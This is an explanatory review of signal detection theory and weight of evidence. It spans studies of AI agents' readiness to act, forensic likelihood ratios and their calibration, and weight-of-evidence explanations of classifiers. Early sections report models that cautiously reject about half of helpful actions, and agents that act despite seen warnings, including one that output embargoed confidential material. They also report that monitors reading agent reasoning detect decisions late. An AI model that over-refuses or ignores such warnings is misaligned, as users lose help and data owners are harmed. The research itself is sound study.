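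The theory assumes that the evidence x varies normally from case to case, with an average of +d′/2 when action is warranted and −d′/2 when it is not. The agent acts when x is above c. Dividing one normal density by the other shows that evidence x is exp(d′x) times as probable when action is warranted, so an agent with criterion c requires a ratio of at least exp(d′c). Three invented agents show the difference:

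| Agent (invented) | H | F | d′ | c | Ratio required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 7% | 1.48 | +0.74 | 3.0 |
| Eager | 93% | 50% | 1.48 | −0.74 | 0.34 |
| Poorly informed | 50% | 40% | 0.25 | +0.13 | 1.03 |

The cautious and poorly informed agents both hold back from half of the warranted actions. The cautious one would improve its hit rate by requiring less evidence. If the poorly informed one did the same, its false alarms would rise almost as fast as its hits. The cautious and eager agents have the same accuracy, 71.5% on an even mix of cases, but need opposite corrections.

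### FlipAct

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers introduced FlipAct, a test that measures both quantities on a scale of evidence that a fixed rule calculates. Each question describes a physical state and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. The rule scores how much closer the tool brings the state to normal:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

Here, v is how far the state is from normal, δ is the direction in which the tool changes it, and μ is the size of the change. The right answer is "Yes" if ΔU is positive. In a very dry room (v = −2), a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2, and an industrial dehumidifier that removes three scores −3. In a dangerously wet room (v = +3), the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier +3. The model needs the same facts about the tools in both rooms, and only the state changes the answer.

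Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models and fitted a curve to each one's answers:

log-odds of "Yes" = a(ΔU − τ) = aΔU − aτ

The slope a is the sensitivity and τ is the criterion. In this form, a cautious criterion adds a constant negative term that opposes "Yes" on every question. For Qwen3-8B, a was 0.47 and τ was 2.33, so the constant was about −1.1 nats. An action that improved the state by two steps would add about +0.9, so the model would still slightly favour "No". The constant cancels when the log-odds of two questions are compared, so the comparison would not reveal this opposition.

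The researchers could estimate the criterion well for 21 of the models that answered without written reasoning, and 18 of these were cautious. The median model accepted only about half of the helpful actions.

The answers depended much more on the sign of the evidence than on its size. The share of "Yes" answers jumped between ΔU = −1 and ΔU = 0 and was roughly flat on either side. No model accepted actions worth +3 reliably more often than those worth +1. A steady slope therefore fits the answers only roughly. This makes the constants in nats approximate, but the sign of τ is more reliable.

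Some of the apparent caution is just a preference for the word "No". When the researchers reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, "No" became the answer in favour of acting. In 4 of the 16 models tested, the caution was mostly this preference. The other 12 stayed cautious after the researchers corrected for it.

The criterion can also change without a clear change in sensitivity. The team added a vector to Qwen3-8B's activations that made it readier to say "Yes", then trained an unmodified copy to match the resulting answers. The copy's criterion fell from +2.33 to −2.11, while its sensitivity went from 0.47 to 0.55, which was not significant. Most of the criterion shift was a stronger preference for "Yes". But the copy also became readier to act in two tests without yes-or-no answers, more so than a copy that had learned only to favour "Yes".

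### AgentAbstain

The caution in FlipAct does not carry over to agents with real tasks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but in the other a single change means that it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses would get no pairs right.

Across 17 models, the average was 80.6% on the tasks that called for action and 59.1% on those that called for holding back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was almost level at 59.4%, but its errors were different. Treating success on the first kind of task as H and failure on the second as F gives a rough idea of why:

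| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

These values are approximate, partly because an agent can fail a task for reasons other than holding back. Still, most of the models leaned toward acting, whereas most models in FlipAct leaned against it. The two studies tested different models, and a request to complete a task probably pushes an agent toward acting more than a question about whether to act does. Dong and colleagues also found that a model's criterion in FlipAct did not consistently predict its criterion on other tests.

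In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label marking some material as confidential and embargoed, then produced the material. This suggests that other pressures outweighed the warning. It doesn't prove it, because Liu and colleagues could see the warning in the text but couldn't see how much it influenced the model.

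### Sentences that push toward or away from an action

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can also test how individual sentences push an agent toward or away from an action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The researchers stopped its reasoning at many points, made it choose one of four moves immediately, and recorded the probability of each move.

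The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the text explicitly stated a decision, the most probable move had nearly always settled already, a median of 523 tokens earlier. A monitor that waits for the agent to state its decision would therefore usually detect it late.

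The researchers then added single sentences at 240 of these points. An opposing sentence said that the second most likely move was correct, a supporting one backed the current favourite and a neutral one backed neither. The neutral sentence changed the favourite in 9.6% of cases. The supporting sentence raised the favourite's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989, which is a rise of roughly 3.4 nats in its log-odds against the other three moves. The effect of the opposing sentence depended on how likely the model already was to make its eventual move:

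| Probability of the eventual move | Share that switched to the opposing sentence's move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

Written reasoning can push a model toward or away from an action. But these sentences named the correct move, so they were closer to instructions than to ordinary evidence such as "there is a wall to the left". The sentences a model writes for itself may have much smaller effects.

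Better information about the grid did not explain most changes in the model's preferred move. In 66 of the 161 cases where its preference changed from a good move to a worse one, the model still answered all six test questions about its current state correctly. As with harm and refusal, the model can act against a relevant fact that is available to it.

The researchers could also predict from the activations how decided the model was, but they had little success changing its choice by altering those activations. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. A monitor could therefore report accurately that an agent was close to a decision without identifying what was pushing it toward that decision.

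The repeated forced choices could provide a signed score for every sentence. If Lₖ is the log-odds of the action after sentence k, the sentence's score is Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁. The scores add up exactly to the change over the whole text:

Lₙ − L₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + … + (Lₙ − Lₙ₋₁)

Okcu and colleagues instead report probabilities and how often the favourite changed. Differences in log-odds would show the change as each sentence appeared, but not what would have happened without that sentence, since the model might have written something equivalent in the next line.

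Resampling can show whether a sentence the model wrote pushes it toward or away from an action. A researcher removes the sentence, has the model write a different one and continue from there many times, and compares how often each action follows. Suppose an agent sends an email in 80 of 100 continuations with the original sentence and in 50 of 100 with replacements. The sentence's score is then log(80/20) − log(50/50), or about +1.4 nats toward sending. The KL divergence between the two sets of outcomes would not show this direction, and the same limitation applies when researchers use it to score edges in a circuit.

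## What is weight of evidence, and how do forensic scientists use it?

A sentence's resampling score is a difference between two log-odds. Weight of evidence has the same form, but it measures how much a piece of evidence should change a person's belief in a hypothesis. The weight is positive if the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative if it opposes it. Forensic scientists use it to tell courts how strongly a finding supports one account of events over another, and they have developed ways to check whether the weights they report are right.

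### Bayes' rule in log-odds

Let H₁ and H₂ be competing hypotheses and E a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis once someone has seen the evidence (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) · P(H₁) / P(E)

P(H₂ | E) = P(E | H₂) · P(H₂) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), much as the softmax total cancels in a comparison of two tokens. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

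log [P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E)] = log [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] + log [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the evidence, so evidence that fits H₁ perfectly still has a weight of zero if it fits H₂ equally well. Two people with very different prior odds can agree on the weight, at least when each hypothesis describes a single definite situation.

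### Bans and decibans

Alan Turing used this sum to break German ciphers during the Second World War. He explained it with a homelier example in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades. The question is whether a certain man died of heart failure. One man in five does, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Turing then adds three facts about the man, using figures that he calls "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate":

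| Evidence | Probability if heart failure | Probability if another cause | Likelihood ratio | Weight, in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | +3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | +10.0 |

The weights add up to +18.1. The prior odds of 1 to 4 are −6.0 decibans, so the posterior log-odds are +12.1, or about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. Adding the weights assumes that the three facts are independent, both among men who die of heart failure and among men who don't.

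A ban is a factor of ten in the odds, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban, so a likelihood ratio converts to 10 · log₁₀(ratio) decibans. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), the statistician I. J. Good, who was Turing's assistant in 1941, traces the name to the town of Banbury, where printers produced tens of thousands of sheets on which the codebreakers entered their weights. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person can notice. One nat is about 4.3 decibans.

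The philosopher C. S. Peirce used the phrase "weight of evidence" for something similar in 1878. Good initially credited him with the same definition, but later wrote only that Peirce had come very close to it.

### Why true hypotheses collect evidence against them

Good's survey *Weight of Evidence* compares a fair die with a loaded one that lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die, so rolling one adds about 3 decibans of evidence that the die is loaded. Any other number has a likelihood ratio of (2/3)/(5/6), or 4/5, so it subtracts about 1 deciban.

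Even a loaded die shows a number other than six on two throws out of three, so most throws count against the true hypothesis that it is loaded. But each six adds enough weight in favour of that hypothesis to make the average positive, at about +0.36 decibans per throw. Turing proved the general result, which Good gives in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, that the expected weight in favour of a true hypothesis is positive unless the evidence is irrelevant.

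The total can vary a great deal around that average. Turing also showed that if the weight for a true hypothesis follows a normal distribution, its variance in nats is twice its mean. Good called this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (2003). In decibans, the standard deviation is about three times the square root of the mean. If an investigation should yield 16 decibans on average, a factor of 40, the standard deviation is about 12. About one such investigation in six will yield less than 4 decibans, and about one in eleven will point towards the wrong hypothesis.

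Good's measure is a net score. The economist John Maynard Keynes had used "weight" for a different quantity, which grows with every relevant piece of evidence, whichever side it favours. Good thought this a "crummy" concept, but he suggested calculating it by adding up the absolute values of the individual weights. For items worth +20 and −6 decibans, Good's weight is 14 and Keynes's is 26. Together, these two numbers give the total for each side, since half their sum is 20 and half their difference is 6.

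### The chain rule

Evidence is often not independent, and Good's chain rule covers that case. If H is the hypothesis, W(H : E) is the weight in its favour provided by E, and the alternative is that H is false, then

W(H : E₁ and E₂) = W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ | E₁)

The second term is the weight of E₂ for someone who already knows E₁. If E₂ only repeats E₁, that term is zero, so repeating evidence adds no support.

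The following case is invented. Somebody broke a window, and before any forensic evidence the court puts the odds that the suspect did it at 1 to 1,000. An examiner finds matching glass on the suspect's jacket but none in the suspect's shoes. The probabilities are:

| Finding (invented) | Suspect broke the window | Someone else did |
|---|---|---|
| Matching glass on the jacket | 50% | 0.5% |
| Clean shoes, if there is glass on the jacket | 20% | 80% |
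| Clean shoes, if there is no glass on the jacket | 80% | 100% |

The first row gives a likelihood ratio of 100 and the second a ratio of 1/4:

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Weight, in decibans | Log-odds so far | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | – | −30 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Glass on the jacket | 100 | +20 | −10 | 1 to 10 |
| Clean shoes, given the glass | 1/4 | −6 | −16 | 1 to 40 |

Together the two findings multiply the odds by 25, but the probability that the suspect broke the window is still only about 2.4%.

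Suppose the examiner had weighed the clean shoes without considering the jacket. Averaged over both possibilities for the jacket, the probability of clean shoes is 50% if the suspect broke the window and 99.9% if someone else did. The ratio is about 1/2, or −3 decibans. Adding this to the +20 would give final odds of 1 to 20, twice the correct odds, because clean shoes are stronger evidence that the suspect didn't break the window when there is glass on their jacket.

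The examiner could also take the findings in the opposite order. The clean shoes then have a weight of −3, and the glass on the jacket, given the clean shoes, has a weight of +17. The total is +14 in either order, but the weight of each finding changes, so a list of weights is hard to interpret unless it includes the order.

### What the expert reports and what the court decides

Before calculating a likelihood ratio, a forensic examiner needs two propositions, usually one from the prosecution and one from the defence. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* notes that the two must exclude each other but need not cover every possibility. A high ratio can therefore favour the better of two poor explanations. Changing the defence proposition from "a stranger left this blood" to "the suspect's brother left it" changes the ratio. An examiner who chose the propositions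 after seeing the results could therefore pick a pair that favoured one side.

The examiner reports the likelihood ratio and leaves the prior odds to the court because, according to *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"*, the prior depends on all the other information in the case, which is outside the expert's field. Setting a prior is also difficult for the court. Good warned that jurors should not treat the fact that the accused is on trial as a reason to raise the prior, since the reasons for the charge will come up again as evidence and would be counted twice.

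To calculate the ratio, the examiner needs data on how common the finding is. Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios*, describes the top of the fraction as similarity to the suspect and the bottom as typicality in the relevant population. He simulated a population in which a measurement has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. One suspect's measurements average 0 and another's average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a trace from the crime scene exactly matches the first suspect's average, the ratio is about 2.2. If it exactly matches the second suspect's average, the ratio is 3.3, because fewer people in the population have values near 2. Methods that scored only similarity performed poorly in Morrison's tests.

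Simulation was necessary because the true ratio depends on the true distribution in a real population, which nobody knows. Examiners estimate the ratio from a sample, and a sample from the wrong population can make a common feature look rare.

### Verbal scales and the current standard

Many experts translate ratios into phrases such as "strong support". These are easier to say in court, but a juror can't multiply prior odds by a phrase. The phrases also may not match the evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of faces that most examiners reported as strong support for a single person. The calculated ratio for that pair was about 27, or 14 decibans. On the scale of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), "strong support" means a ratio between 10,000 and 1,000,000, or 40 to 60 decibans. Some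 scales attach no numbers to their phrases, so part of the gap may come from examiners using the words differently.

Guidance differs on whether experts must give a number. According to *Current state*, a review of how experts assess DNA transfer, the ENFSI guideline requires a numerical probability and allows no assessment without a ratio. Codes in the United Kingdom and Australia let experts judge the value of evidence in words where appropriate.

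The current international standard for interpretation, ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025), applies to every forensic discipline, whether the examiner relies on judgement or a statistical model. Laboratories must have documented methods that suit their purpose, and must justify and record any departure from them. Interpretation must also address alternative propositions. The standard does not require a likelihood ratio for every question, since it also covers other types of opinion, including categorical ones. NATA, Australia's accreditation body, announced in *Raising the Bar* (2026) that Australian laboratories can already seek accreditation to the standard.

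### The likelihood ratio of a likelihood ratio

A documented method can still produce ratios that are too large or too small. One check is to treat the reported ratio itself as a piece of evidence and ask how strong it is. Good listed the answer among his properties: the weight of evidence of a weight of evidence is the same weight. In *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025), Noé, Nautsch and colleagues use this property to define calibration. For every value r that a system reports,

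P(system reports r | H₁) / P(system reports r | H₂) = r

A reported likelihood ratio of 100 should be 100 times as common when H₁ is true as when H₂ is true. Ratios from a computer model can fail this test because the model's assumptions about the data may be wrong.

Suppose a voice-comparison system (many of these now use neural networks) reports only two values, 100 and 1/100. A laboratory tests it on 20 pairs of recordings for which it knows the answer:

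| Pairs (invented) | System reports 100 | System reports 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 8 | 2 |
| Different speakers | 2 | 8 |

The system reports 100 for 80% of same-speaker pairs and 20% of different-speaker pairs, so that report is worth a ratio of only 4. Likewise, a report of 1/100 is worth 1/4. The system chooses the right side in 16 of the 20 pairs, but it overstates its evidence by 14 decibans each time.

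### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, measures a system's overall performance on such a test. With N₁ pairs for which H₁ is true and N₂ for which H₂ is true, it is

Cllr = ½ · [ (1/N₁) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRᵢ) + (1/N₂) Σ log₂(1 + LRⱼ) ]

The first sum runs over the pairs for which H₁ is true and the second over the others. If the prior odds are even, a likelihood ratio LR gives H₁ a probability of LR/(1 + LR), and log₂(1 + 1/LR) is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the penalty is the same kind as a language model's training loss. A perfect system would score 0, and a system that always reports a ratio of 1, which gives no information, scores 1.

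In the voice test, a report of 100 costs 0.014 when the speakers are the same and 6.66 when they are different. The costs for a report of 1/100 are the reverse. Each half of the formula therefore has the same average:

Cllr = 0.8 × 0.014 + 0.2 × 6.66 = 1.34

This is worse than the score for always reporting 1, because the penalties for the system's confident mistakes outweigh everything it gets right.

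To find out how much of the cost comes from poor calibration, researchers replace the reported ratios with the values that make Cllr as low as possible on the test data, without reversing the order of any two pairs. Here those values are 4 and 1/4:

lowest Cllr = 0.8 × log₂(1.25) + 0.2 × log₂(5) = 0.72

The 0.72 reflects discrimination, which is how well the system separates the two kinds of pair. The remaining 0.62 is calibration loss, which the laboratory could largely remove by correcting the reported numbers. A system that always reports 1 has no calibration loss, but it doesn't separate the pairs at all.

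The correction uses the answers from the test, so with only 20 pairs the 0.72 is probably too optimistic. The test pairs also need to resemble casework. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) calls for calibration and validation under casework conditions, since a system that is well calibrated on clear studio recordings may overstate the strength of evidence from a noisy telephone call.

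### Should a likelihood ratio come with a range?

Statisticians Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, object to the way that experts pass their ratios to courts. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), they point out that Bayes' rule tells a juror to multiply the juror's own prior odds by the juror's own likelihood ratio. Forensic practice substitutes the expert's:

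posterior odds (juror) = prior odds (juror) × likelihood ratio (expert)

Bayesian decision theory describes how a person should update their own beliefs. Lund and Iyer argue that it gives no reason to replace one person's likelihood ratio with another's.

The two ratios can differ because a proposition such as "someone else left this trace" covers many scenarios, and its probability is an average over them. Suppose the trace would certainly match if it came from the suspect, would match by chance with a probability of 1/1,000 if it came from a stranger, and would match with a probability of 1/10 if it came from the suspect's brother. An expert who considers only strangers reports a ratio of 1,000. A juror who thinks that, if the suspect is innocent, there is a 5% chance that the brother left the trace should calculate

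1 / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 168

With these invented numbers, a fairly small difference in belief reduces the weight from 30 decibans to 22. People can therefore disagree about guilt and still agree on a ratio, but only if they agree on how likely each scenario is within a proposition.

The choice of statistical model is another source of disagreement. Lund and Iyer say that even career statisticians can't identify one model as authoritative. They propose that experts state criteria for a reasonable model, find the range of ratios that such models can produce, and repeat this with stricter and looser criteria. They call the set of assumptions a lattice and the resulting series of ranges an uncertainty pyramid. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2016, they also say that listing the assumptions behind a single ratio makes it transparent but does not make it transferable to someone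 with different assumptions.

Many forensic statisticians disagree. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) published a commentary challenging the paper's claim that Bayesian theory doesn't support using the ratio to transfer information. Others reject the idea of a range altogether, for reasons Cereda (2015) describes in *Impact of model choice on LR assessment*. For a strict Bayesian, probability already expresses all of the expert's uncertainty, including doubts about the model and its parameters. The expert averages over those doubts to get one number, so no uncertainty remains for a range to express.

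To see how this works, suppose an expert thinks that a DNA profile is equally likely to occur in 1 in 100 people or 1 in 1,000. If θ is the frequency, the probability that both the trace and the suspect have the profile is θ if the trace is the suspect's and θ² if it comes from an unrelated stranger. The expert averages each over the two possible frequencies and then divides:

0.0055 / 0.0000505 ≈ 109

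The result is much closer to 100, the ratio for the common profile, than to 1,000, the ratio for the rare one, because it already includes the weakening effect of uncertainty about the frequency. If an expert instead reported a range of "100 to 1,000", a juror might reasonably take the middle and overestimate the strength of the evidence.

Cereda thinks each position is correct in its own setting. Frequentist statisticians treat the profile's frequency as fixed but unknown and have to estimate it, so they should report the error in their estimate. A full Bayesian has nothing to estimate, but in practice even committed Bayesians choose convenient models and priors, and Cereda thinks they too should account for the resulting uncertainty.

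The argument for a single number seems right for an expert deciding alone. It is less convincing as a reply to Lund and Iyer, because a juror cannot tell from an average over the expert's doubts what the number would be under the juror's own assumptions. An expert could report 109 as the best single figure and show how it changes under other defensible models, as long as the juror knows that the range is not a further reason to discount the 109.

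Tests on known cases help with some of this. Lund and Iyer accept that a ratio can be useful without a full uncertainty analysis if enough data show how the method performs, and a low Cllr is evidence of that kind. But they point out that the choice of test cases is also subjective.

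## How has weight of evidence been used to explain machine-learning decisions?

A forensic examiner needs two hypotheses and some evidence to calculate a weight. With a classifier, the classes can serve as hypotheses and the parts of the input as evidence. But most classifiers calculate the probability of each class given the input, while a likelihood ratio requires the probability of the input given each class.

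### From a prediction to a list of signed weights

*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for using weight of evidence to explain machine-learning decisions. In 2021, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues developed the method further and tested it with users. One of their examples is a model that diagnoses flu.

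The method starts by choosing a hypothesis and a contrast. Comparing flu with every other disease at once would explain little, so the method rules out classes in stages. It might compare viral diseases with bacterial ones, and then flu with the other viral diseases. It also groups the inputs, for instance by putting related symptoms together or dividing an image into squares. Each group then gets a weight:

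weight of group i = log [P(group i | earlier groups, hypothesis) / P(group i | earlier groups, contrast)]

The weights follow Good's chain rule, so each one can depend on the order of the groups. At every stage, the user sees the prior log-odds, the signed weights and their total.

The 2019 paper applies the method to a model that classifies breast tumours. For one tumour, the prior log-odds, radius and area all counted slightly against "malignant". The concavity and compactness of the cells counted strongly for it, and the model predicted "malignant". A ranking of only positive scores would have left out the radius and area.

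If the classes have no natural grouping, the 2021 method searches for one. It picks the set containing the predicted class that the input favours most strongly over the remaining classes, with a penalty for sets much larger or smaller than half the classes. The search keeps the explanation short, but it chooses the hypotheses after seeing the evidence, so it will tend to find the comparison that makes the prediction look best supported. A grouping fixed in advance, such as viral against bacterial, avoids this problem.

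### Where the likelihoods come from

Some models already calculate the likelihoods that weight of evidence requires. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, estimates how common each input value is within each class and treats the inputs as independent. For other models, the researchers estimate the likelihoods with a separate model. They fit it to the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels because they want to explain what the classifier does, even when it is wrong. In 2019 they used this approach on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Parts of one image counted strongly for "9 or 4" over "3 or 7" because they would be unusual in a 3 or a 7.

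The weights then come from the fitted model, and adding them to the prior may not give the classifier's own log-odds. A user would need to see the difference to know how much the explanation leaves out.

Fitting the likelihoods is also hard for complicated inputs. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest treating the groups as independent if the full calculation isn't feasible. The broken-window case from the previous section shows what this can do. The two findings were glass on the suspect's jacket and no glass in the shoes:

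| Method | Glass on jacket | Clean shoes | Sum, in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain rule, jacket first | +20 | −6 | +14 |
| Each finding by itself | +20 | −3 | +17 |
| Each finding, given the other | +17 | −6 | +11 |

Weighing each finding by itself, as naive Bayes does, gives a total that is 3 decibans too high.

The last row shows the scores that prediction-difference methods, an older family of tools, would give. These methods compare a model's log-odds for a class with and without one input, usually removing the input by averaging over the values it could have taken. The difference is the weight of that input given all the others. It doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, but the scores generally don't add up to the total. If two inputs carry the same information, each can score zero because the other is still there.

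### How stable and how clear are the explanations?

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested how well the weights can be estimated by hiding a naive Bayes classifier's likelihoods and estimating them from a limited number of its predictions. The estimates improved with more data and got worse as the number of inputs grew. But the estimating model was also naive Bayes, so the test didn't include error from fitting the wrong kind of model, which is probably the larger concern for a neural network.

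They also tested whether small changes to an input produce large changes in the explanation. For an input x, the measure is the largest value of

(change in the explanation) / (change in the input)

among nearby inputs. A high value means that the explanation is unstable, and a value close to zero means that it hardly responds to the input. The researchers consider values somewhat below 1 preferable.

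They compared their method with LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used attribution methods. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. SHAP estimates how much the prediction changes when inputs are dropped. On all but one of the standard datasets, weight of evidence came at least as close to the ideal as both LIME and SHAP. The classifier was again naive Bayes, which suits weight of evidence particularly well.

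Ten machine-learning practitioners then tried the method. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they used it to answer questions about a model that sorts news articles into six categories, such as "Business" and "Lifestyle". Seven of the ten struggled with prior probabilities, which took up a third of the tutorial time on average. Most ignored the priors or used them incorrectly.

They still managed to answer the later questions that depended on priors, possibly because the tool also displayed the resulting class probabilities. Seven participants correctly explained why the model had ruled out particular categories. Two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative input value. This seems an easy mistake, since a low word count can be strong positive evidence for a category. Printing "for" and "against" next to the numbers might prevent it.

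The study had no group using LIME or SHAP, so it can't show whether weights of evidence are easier to understand than other scores.

The tutorial also described weights in words, calling a likelihood ratio of 10 to 100 "strong" evidence and anything above 100 "decisive". On the European forensic scale, the threshold for "strong support" is at least a hundred times as high, so a user familiar with one scale could badly misjudge evidence described on the other.

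### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Signed weights could also change what a decision aid shows. Most aids recommend an answer and then explain it. The computer scientist Tim Miller argues that this draws people's attention to a single hypothesis, which they accept or reject without properly considering the others. Some people follow wrong recommendations (over-reliance) or dismiss right ones (under-reliance). Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person picks a hypothesis and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The system need not recommend anything, and the person remains in control of the decision.

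Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this idea using the weights from the 2021 method. An earlier tool called ExplainD had already displayed positive and negative evidence from a naive Bayes classifier, but only for choices between two classes. Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, including its age, its location and the quality of its construction. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

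- 102 people saw the model's recommendation and the weights for it.
- 99 people saw the same weights, but not the recommendation or the price they referred to.
- 101 people saw the weights for all three prices and no recommendation.

Each participant judged twelve houses, and the model was wrong about six of them. Participants divided 100 points between the three prices to show how likely they thought each one was. The researchers scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence in their answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so a lower score is better.

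| Group | Brier score | Followed the model when it was wrong | Departed from the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its weights | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Weights only | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Weights for every price | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The group with weights for every price had a significantly better Brier score than either of the other groups and took no longer, but the improvement was small. Someone who always gave their favourite answer a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any group's average.

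Hiding the recommendation seems to explain the fall in over-reliance, since the two groups that saw no recommendation had almost the same rate. Showing the weights for every price mainly reduced under-reliance, from 41.3% to 24.4%. A fourth group with both a recommendation and all the weights would have helped separate the two effects.

The results also depend on how often the model is wrong. If the model had been right about 90% of the houses and people had behaved the same way, those who saw a recommendation would have chosen the right price at least 74% of the time, and those who saw all the weights at most 73%. People might behave differently with a more accurate model, but evaluative AI is probably most useful when a model makes frequent mistakes.

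In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices in writing. On most questions, those who saw the weights for every price referred to the evidence more than the other groups did. Some noticed that two prices had similar support and said they were unsure. A list of weights for only the recommended price would not have shown them the similarity.

Seeing signed weights didn't stop people from following a model whose evidence was wrong. For one house, all the weights for "medium" were positive and the evidence against "high" was strong. Everyone who saw the weights for every price category chose "medium", but the true answer was "high". The model was a naive Bayes classifier, so it treated the age of a house and the quality of its construction as independent. This can count related facts twice, which may make some evidence look stronger than it is.

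Le and colleagues also suggest letting users multiply each weight by its importance. A doctor looking at a skin image could set the weight for dense hair to zero. This sensibly removes an irrelevant input, but the new total is no longer a likelihood ratio, and a record of the decision should show what the user changed.

### Voices as lists of attributes

Forensic laboratories have a more direct use for these ideas, because many already report likelihood ratios. In voice comparison, a neural network usually turns each recording into a long vector, and a formula converts the similarity of two vectors into a likelihood ratio. The court receives only this ratio, with no explanation of what produced it.

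BA-LR (binary-attribute-based likelihood ratio) divides a likelihood ratio into parts. In *Forensic speaker recognition with BA-LR*, Ben-Amor, Bonastre and van der Vloed (2024) start with a network trained to tell speakers apart. They modify its last layer so that many outputs are zero, then record each output as 1 (present) or 0 (absent), which gives 205 usable attributes for each recording.

Each attribute has three properties estimated from a reference population: how common it is among speakers, how often the network misses it, and how often the network detects it by mistake. The system uses these to calculate a likelihood ratio for each attribute, which depends on whether the attribute is present in both recordings, one or neither. A rare attribute counts for more than a common one. If detection were perfect, sharing an attribute that 5% of speakers have would give a ratio of 1/0.05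 = 20, or 13 decibans.

The system then multiplies the 205 ratios, which assumes that the attributes are independent. If two attributes always occurred together, sharing them would add 26 decibans instead of 13. Ben-Amor and colleagues found fairly low correlations between the attributes, but they warn that the remaining correlation could still inflate the total.

They tested the system on Dutch recordings made under realistic conditions. The error rate in the table is the one at which the system wrongly matches different speakers as often as it fails to match the same speaker. The other columns show Cllr, the cost measure from the previous section, where 0 is perfect and 1 means no information:

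| Recordings | Error rate | Cllr before calibration | Cllr after calibrating the total | Cllr after reweighting the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 0.4–1.2% | 0.59–0.64 | 0.03–0.08 | 0.02–0.10 |
| Distant microphone | 2.1–4.3% | 1.71–8.26 | 0.10–0.16 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Intercepted telephone | 10.1–12.6% | 8.78–10.2 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.27–0.30 |

Before calibration, the ratios for telephone calls were far worse than having no information, although the system ranked the pairs reasonably well. Even a court that could see all 205 contributions would have been badly misled by their sum. These figures come from the best of 15 random splits of the data, so they are probably a little optimistic.

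The calibration in the fourth column shifts and scales the total. The method in the last column multiplies each attribute's log-ratio by its own learned factor and drops some attributes, keeping between 101 and 159 of them. It works better on telephone calls, but the individual entries become harder to interpret. The method standardises each log-ratio before multiplying it, so zero no longer means "no evidence". The learned factors can also be negative, so an attribute that supported a match could end up counting against it.

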